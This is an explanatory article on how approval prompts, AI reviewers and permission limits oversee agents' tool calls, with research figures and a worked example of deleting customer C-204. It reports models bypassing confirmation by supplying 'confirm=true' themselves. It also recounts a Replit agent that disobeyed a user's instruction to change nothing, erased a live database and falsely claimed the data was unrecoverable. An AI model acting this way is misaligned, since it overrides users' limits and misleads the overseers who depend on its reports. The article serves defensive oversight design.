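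This reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

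When dangerous calls are rare, most of the calls a reviewer blocks can be harmless, even if its false alarm rate is low. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, this reviewer would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones. Blocking a harmless call does little harm if the agent can find another way to finish its task.

People may be much worse than the model at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers replaced one permission prompt for each tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the model blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But users still approve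 97% of permission prompts in real use.

Models that review an agent's actions do much worse when an action looks ordinary. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) tested the reviewers in three products on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The reviewers approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed in the test scenario, and blocked 10–37% of authorised ones.

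Much of this was hardly the reviewers' fault. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs. One request asked for the removal of old experiment files, for instance, without saying that only the user's own files could go. More capable models didn't solve this problem. The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again:

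| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents themselves received the rules and repeated 128 tasks each, none proposed a forbidden action. This is close to a best case, because the researchers derived the rules from the benchmark's answers, and few users would state their wishes so completely. Some errors also remained. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually citing their reversibility or limited scale.

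A rule about ownership helps only if the reviewer can find out who owns the target, and a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. In tests of several models with the rules stated, reviewers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they couldn't see the tools' outputs and 4% when they could. Hiding outputs from a reviewer protects it from instructions planted in them, but also hides facts about the target.

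A host can avoid some of this trade-off by fetching a few trusted facts itself. Claude Code now gives its reviewer the project's current status before the reviewer evaluates a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For C-204, the host would fetch the file count and subscription status just before the deletion and give them to the reviewing model with the call.

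## What would a reviewer need to see?

A file count and a subscription status would help someone review the deletion of C-204, but not a calendar invitation or a rented server. Each kind of effect raises its own question. A deletion can remove dependents, an edit can send messages and start automations, a move can add readers, and a server can keep charging after the agent has finished with it. After a timeout, the host may send any of these calls twice. The reviewer also has to know what the identifier stands for, whether anyone can undo the call, and what nobody has managed to find out. That makes eight facts:

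| What the reviewer needs to know | Who can supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the identifier stands for, and in which account | Provider | The host looks up the identifier in the call itself |
| What else the call will delete | Provider, and the tool's author if the tool sends several requests | A dry run, or a count of dependents in the live account |
| Who will get a message, and which automations will start | Provider for its own emails and webhooks, account administrators for rules in other systems | A list of recipients and webhooks, and a question to whoever runs each receiving system |
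| Who has access before and after | Provider, and the administrator of the staff directory for groups | A comparison of the two lists of people |
| The most it can cost, and whether charges continue | Provider for the price and quantity, account administrator for the contract | A cost estimate, or a maximum set in the request |
| Whether it can be undone, by whom and until when | Provider, and the account administrator for backups | A trial restore of a disposable record |
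| What a retry would do | Provider, tool author and host | A test that the provider recognises an idempotency key and that every attempt carries the same one |
| What remains unknown | Host | A comparison of this list with the lookups that worked |

No single party has all of this information. Only the host can hold the call back before it runs, so the host has to collect the facts. It needs permission to read things the agent's task may not require, such as the members of a group. A separate read-only key is a sensible way to provide that permission.

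An MCP server can supply some facts itself. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server can answer a call with the result type `input_required` and a question for the user. The host shows the question and resends the call with the user's answer. A server for the invented provider could count C-204's files and include the number in the question.

"It can be undone" is the easiest entry to get wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets three conditions for an exact restoration: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the caller already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A backup meets only the first condition. In tests where a colleague edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time, while a merge kept it if the two edits were in separate paragraphs.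 A reviewer therefore also needs to know what later work an undo would destroy.

### Reviewing C-204 twice

Suppose a user has asked the agent to remove duplicate customers, and the host shows this prompt:

```
Allow delete_customer?
id: C-204
```

The tool's name fits the task, and C-204 could well be a duplicate. The prompt contains no reason to reject the call, so a reviewer who has just approved six similar deletions will probably approve this one too.

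Now suppose the host looks up the facts before asking:

| Fact | What the host found |
|---|---|
| Object | Hollis Catering, a paying customer in the live account. C-377 has the same name and no orders |
| Dependents | 1 active subscription, 1 workspace, 1,200 files |
| Messages and automations | Webhooks to the accounting system and a delivery firm |
| Access to the workspace | 4 colleagues now, none afterwards |
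| Cost | No fee, but €90 a month in income stops |
| Undo | Last night's backup holds the files. Nobody can restore the subscription or the card details |
| Retry | A second DELETE would remove nothing more |
| Unknown | Whether the provider emails the 4 colleagues, and what the delivery firm does when notified |

The top row is enough to refuse the call, because it targets C-204 and the user wanted to remove the duplicate, C-377. Some hosts would let the reviewer correct the mistake. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve a call, reject it or edit its arguments. After an edit, the host has to look up the facts again, because the ones shown describe C-204.

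In other circumstances, the decision would depend on other rows. If Hollis Catering had closed down and no duplicate existed, the lost income would no longer be a reason to refuse, but the four colleagues might still need the files. The reviewer could approve the deletion once somebody had copied them. The main worry would then be the delivery firm, and somebody could phone to ask whether it had a van on the way. The retry row makes no difference here, though for a payment it might be the most important of the eight.

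The facts can also show that deletion is the wrong operation. If the aim is only to stop the billing, Chargebee suggests cancelling or pausing the subscription. The payment company Polar's page *Delete Customer* recommends the call only for deleting a user from your own service, and otherwise recommends an endpoint that cancels one subscription or revokes one benefit. A host could offer the narrower call next to the "allow" button.

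### Does anyone ask the user?

All this assumes that the host pauses for approval before making a call. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, checked the code of 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building them. In a default setup, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, including all 16 toolkits and 16 of the 25 finished applications, among them Cline, Goose and LibreChat. Seven hosts, including Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI, normally required approval. Codex CLI used the tool's annotations to decide whether to require it, and Qwen Code left that decision to a language model.

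The MCP server can also request confirmation by sending the host a question for the user. Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation (95% interval: 82% to 95%). They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Some of the tools without confirmation had a destructive label, which doesn't stop a call.

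A server that asks for confirmation may still act without a person's approval. In the sample, 168 destructive tools asked the user by default. If the host couldn't pass the question on, 38 of them refused to run, 30 ran anyway, and 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could supply itself, such as the argument `confirm=true`. The researchers also tested one of these last tools on six hosts by requesting that a note be deleted. Codex CLI, running with no user present, refused the call, but on the other five hosts the model filled in the argument itself. Stripe's *delete* page describes a similar bypass in its command-line tool, where the `--confirm` flag skips the warning normally shown before a deletion.

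Server developers and toolkit developers both tend to leave approval of tool calls to others. The developers of a server for a mapping program turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Toolkit developers leave approval to whoever builds the application, and 12 of the 16 toolkits provide a way to add it.

Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications and worked out what would happen under different defaults:

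| Default | Destructive pairs that run with no human approval | Non-destructive pairs in which the user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless the tool has a safe label | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a human answer | 0% | 32.5% |

The last column covers tools that an automatic search flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. A "safe label" means the author marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive.

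Passing servers' questions on to users would barely help, because so few servers send any. Prompting for everything without a safe label would close most of the gap, but users would get prompts for two and a half times as many of these harmless pairs. The bottom row looks perfect only if one ignores refusals. In that row, 71% of destructive pairs would fail because the application couldn't pass the question on, including some in which the user had already approved the call in the application's own prompt.

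The 5.4% is also too low because it covers only tools that the automatic search found, and the search missed most destructive tools. When the researchers included the missed tools, the figure for all 41 hosts rose to at least 10.6%. The percentages are shares of pairs, not of calls or users, so a popular host has no more weight than an obscure one. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the current 60.7% to 47.5%.

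Of Yao and colleagues' 25 applications, 8 (32%) had a rule that stopped at least some calls by default. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) independently found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of 1,714 applications, which is reasonably consistent with that figure.

### Can more detail and more prompts defeat review?

The amount of detail in a prompt and the number of prompts are separate concerns, and the evidence on them differs. The obvious objection, that nobody will read eight facts and that users who get twice as many prompts will stop reading any, conflates the two.

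Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested detail. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send `report.csv` to the auditor, an approved recipient, but had built that file from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

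| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The arranged version stated, with links to the evidence, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the call would send it to the auditor. It did not state whether this was allowed.

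More detail clearly helped reviewers in this experiment, although they took longer and rejected a few more legitimate requests. It is less certain that arranging the facts helped. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the arranged facts than with the full log, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers did not do well with either layout when the problem ran through several intermediate files, approving 7 of 30 such requests with each.

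Twelve requests in 20 minutes can't show how people respond after a month of prompts, and people stay alert when half the requests are unsafe. Reviewers did worse in Anthropic's experiment, where paid testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, and describe users who approve everything blindly or switch approval off. They also blame the prompts for showing a command but not its effects. For example, the prompt for `cargo build`, a routine command, looks the same even when running it would let a malicious component read the user's access keys.

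A rough calculation shows how detail and volume interact. Let *p* be the chance that a call is wrong, *L* the loss if it runs, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it and *c* the cost of interrupting the reviewer. Asking is worthwhile if

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose one deletion in a thousand is wrong and costs €5,000. With the best prompt in the table, *d* is about 76%, so asking a reviewer saves 0.001 × 0.76 × €5,000 ≈ €3.80 on average. The reviewer takes 33 seconds, which costs about 28 cents at €30 an hour. If the loss is only €5, as for a private draft, the same prompt saves less than half a cent. If *d* has fallen to 5% because reviewers see too many prompts, asking about the €5,000 deletion saves 25 cents, less than the reviewer's time costs.

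The chance of error, the losses and the wage are invented, and the two values of *d* come from quite different experiments. Still, the calculation suggests that every pointless prompt also makes the important ones less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument by comparing a host that asks for approval five times a day with one that asks five hundred times. The second host's reviewer soon approves without looking, though most people would call that host safer.

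In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt users constantly or to hand the decision to an AI reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and gave users no way to approve any in advance.

### Sorting calls into tiers

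A host can keep prompts rare by asking only about calls that could do lasting harm. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a default policy. The examples here use the invented provider:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Run | Look up C-204 |
| Restorable | The caller can put back the recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | Run, then notify the user | Rename a private file |
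| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Start a small server for an hour |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Add Dana to `event-helpers` |
| Irreversible | Impossible | Never run without a person's approval | Delete C-204 |

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, has a similar scale and requires two people or a special emergency procedure for irreversible deletions.

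The class has to be assigned to each call, not to the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) points out that reading one record and exporting all of them may be calls to the same tool with different arguments. The class depends just as much on stored data. Deleting C-204 in the test account removes an empty record that anyone could recreate, so the host has to look up the target before choosing the tier. MCP's labels can't make these distinctions, and they can't express "compensable" at all. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their own classes, the result was wrong about whether to ask for approval for 61 tools, judged by their own draft ratings.

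Those ratings are open to argument. One of the two researchers, working with an AI assistant, reviewed 148 tools and agreed with the draft for only 75, usually choosing a stricter class when they disagreed. People who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* also agreed only moderately on which were risky. An action can also be reversible and still important. A business can cancel a $4,380-a-month reservation at any time, but it won't get back what it has already paid. Each business will have to decide some of these cases itself.

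Tiers can also remove too many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs with no malicious activity. A rule requiring approval before every change would have interrupted them 1,895 times, and a rule requiring it only for severe actions 1,087 times. They then looked at 29 runs in which hidden instructions had led an agent to a particular harmful action. Requiring approval for every change would have stopped 18 of those actions, and requiring it only for severe ones would have stopped 9.

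The researchers' own rule also treated a web visit as a possible leak if the agent had already read data. It would have stopped all 29, with only nine more interruptions than asking about every change. The sample is small, and the improvement comes entirely from how the researchers classified web visits. But the result suggests that choosing the right moments to ask matters more than asking often.

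Within a prompt, the host can leave out whatever wouldn't affect the decision. For C-204, this would be enough:

```
Delete customer C-204: Hollis Catering, live account, pays €90 a month?
C-377 has the same name and no orders.
Also deletes 1 active subscription and 1,200 files.
4 colleagues lose access to the workspace.
The subscription and card details cannot be restored.
Not known: what the delivery firm does when notified.
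```

A reviewer doesn't need to see that the request has no fee or that retrying it is harmless, because neither fact is a reason to hesitate. The full table can be linked, with the query and time for each entry.

### Rules for unknowns

If the prompt doesn't mention emails, the reviewer can't tell whether the host found none or never looked. The host should therefore omit a fact only after checking it, and list it as unknown if the check fails. Hossain and colleagues similarly keep "unknown" separate from "allowed" and "violation".

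How a reviewer should treat an unknown depends on its worst plausible outcome. Nobody knows whether the provider will email the four colleagues, but four emails matter little next to losing the workspace, so the reviewer can ignore that unknown. If a van is on its way, what the delivery firm will do could matter a great deal, so somebody should find out or the call should wait. Waghmare and Sufi put a tool in the strictest class if the host can't tell what it does at all.

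Blocking everything a monitor can't assess would stop too much harmless work. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of the records from their monitoring system and let it block whatever it couldn't assess, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks, down from at least 83%. Sending those cases to a person, with the missing fact named, would allow some of those tasks to be completed.

UT Austin's slides warn against treating a request as approved because no reviewer is available. In their design, each approval covers one exact effect, works once and expires after 15 minutes. The program checks the important facts again just before it acts, then records what changed so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own report.

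The business also needs to know whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse or edit a call. It also describes tests in which reviewers receive a proposal containing a serious mistake, and the system blocks the call whatever they decide. If nearly everyone approves the planted mistake, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

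### When a limit is better than a question

For some calls, no prompt is good enough. The UT Austin slides retell an incident from July 2025 on Replit, a service for building software with AI. A user had repeatedly told an agent to change nothing, but it sent a destructive change to the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Its access key worked on both the development copy and the live data. A prompt might have stopped the change if the user had read it properly. A key that worked only on the development copy would have stopped it whether or not anyone was watching. (The agent also reported that nobody could restore the data, which turned out to be false.)

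A limit suits an effect that the agent's task never requires. An agent that writes reports doesn't need permission to delete customers, so asking about each attempt wastes the reviewer's time. Limits are also the only option for a job that runs at night with nobody to ask, and usually the better option when calls come too fast to read. Other limits make the remaining approval decisions easier. A spending cap puts an approximate maximum on an unknown cost, and delayed deletion gives the reviewer time to reverse a mistaken approval.

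Another approach is for the user to review the agent's changes after it finishes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds the changes back until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Eleven tasks had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and reversed it in 8 of them, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. This works for files on the user's own computer, but C-204's files are on the provider's servers, and an email can't be held for review once it has been sent.

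Permissions are often too coarse to replace review altogether. An agent that removes duplicates needs permission to delete customers, and that permission covers C-204 as well as C-377. The host could add its own rule against deleting any customer with an active subscription. The agent could then remove C-377 without a prompt, and the reviewer would see only cases the rule can't settle, such as two records with the same name that both have paid orders.
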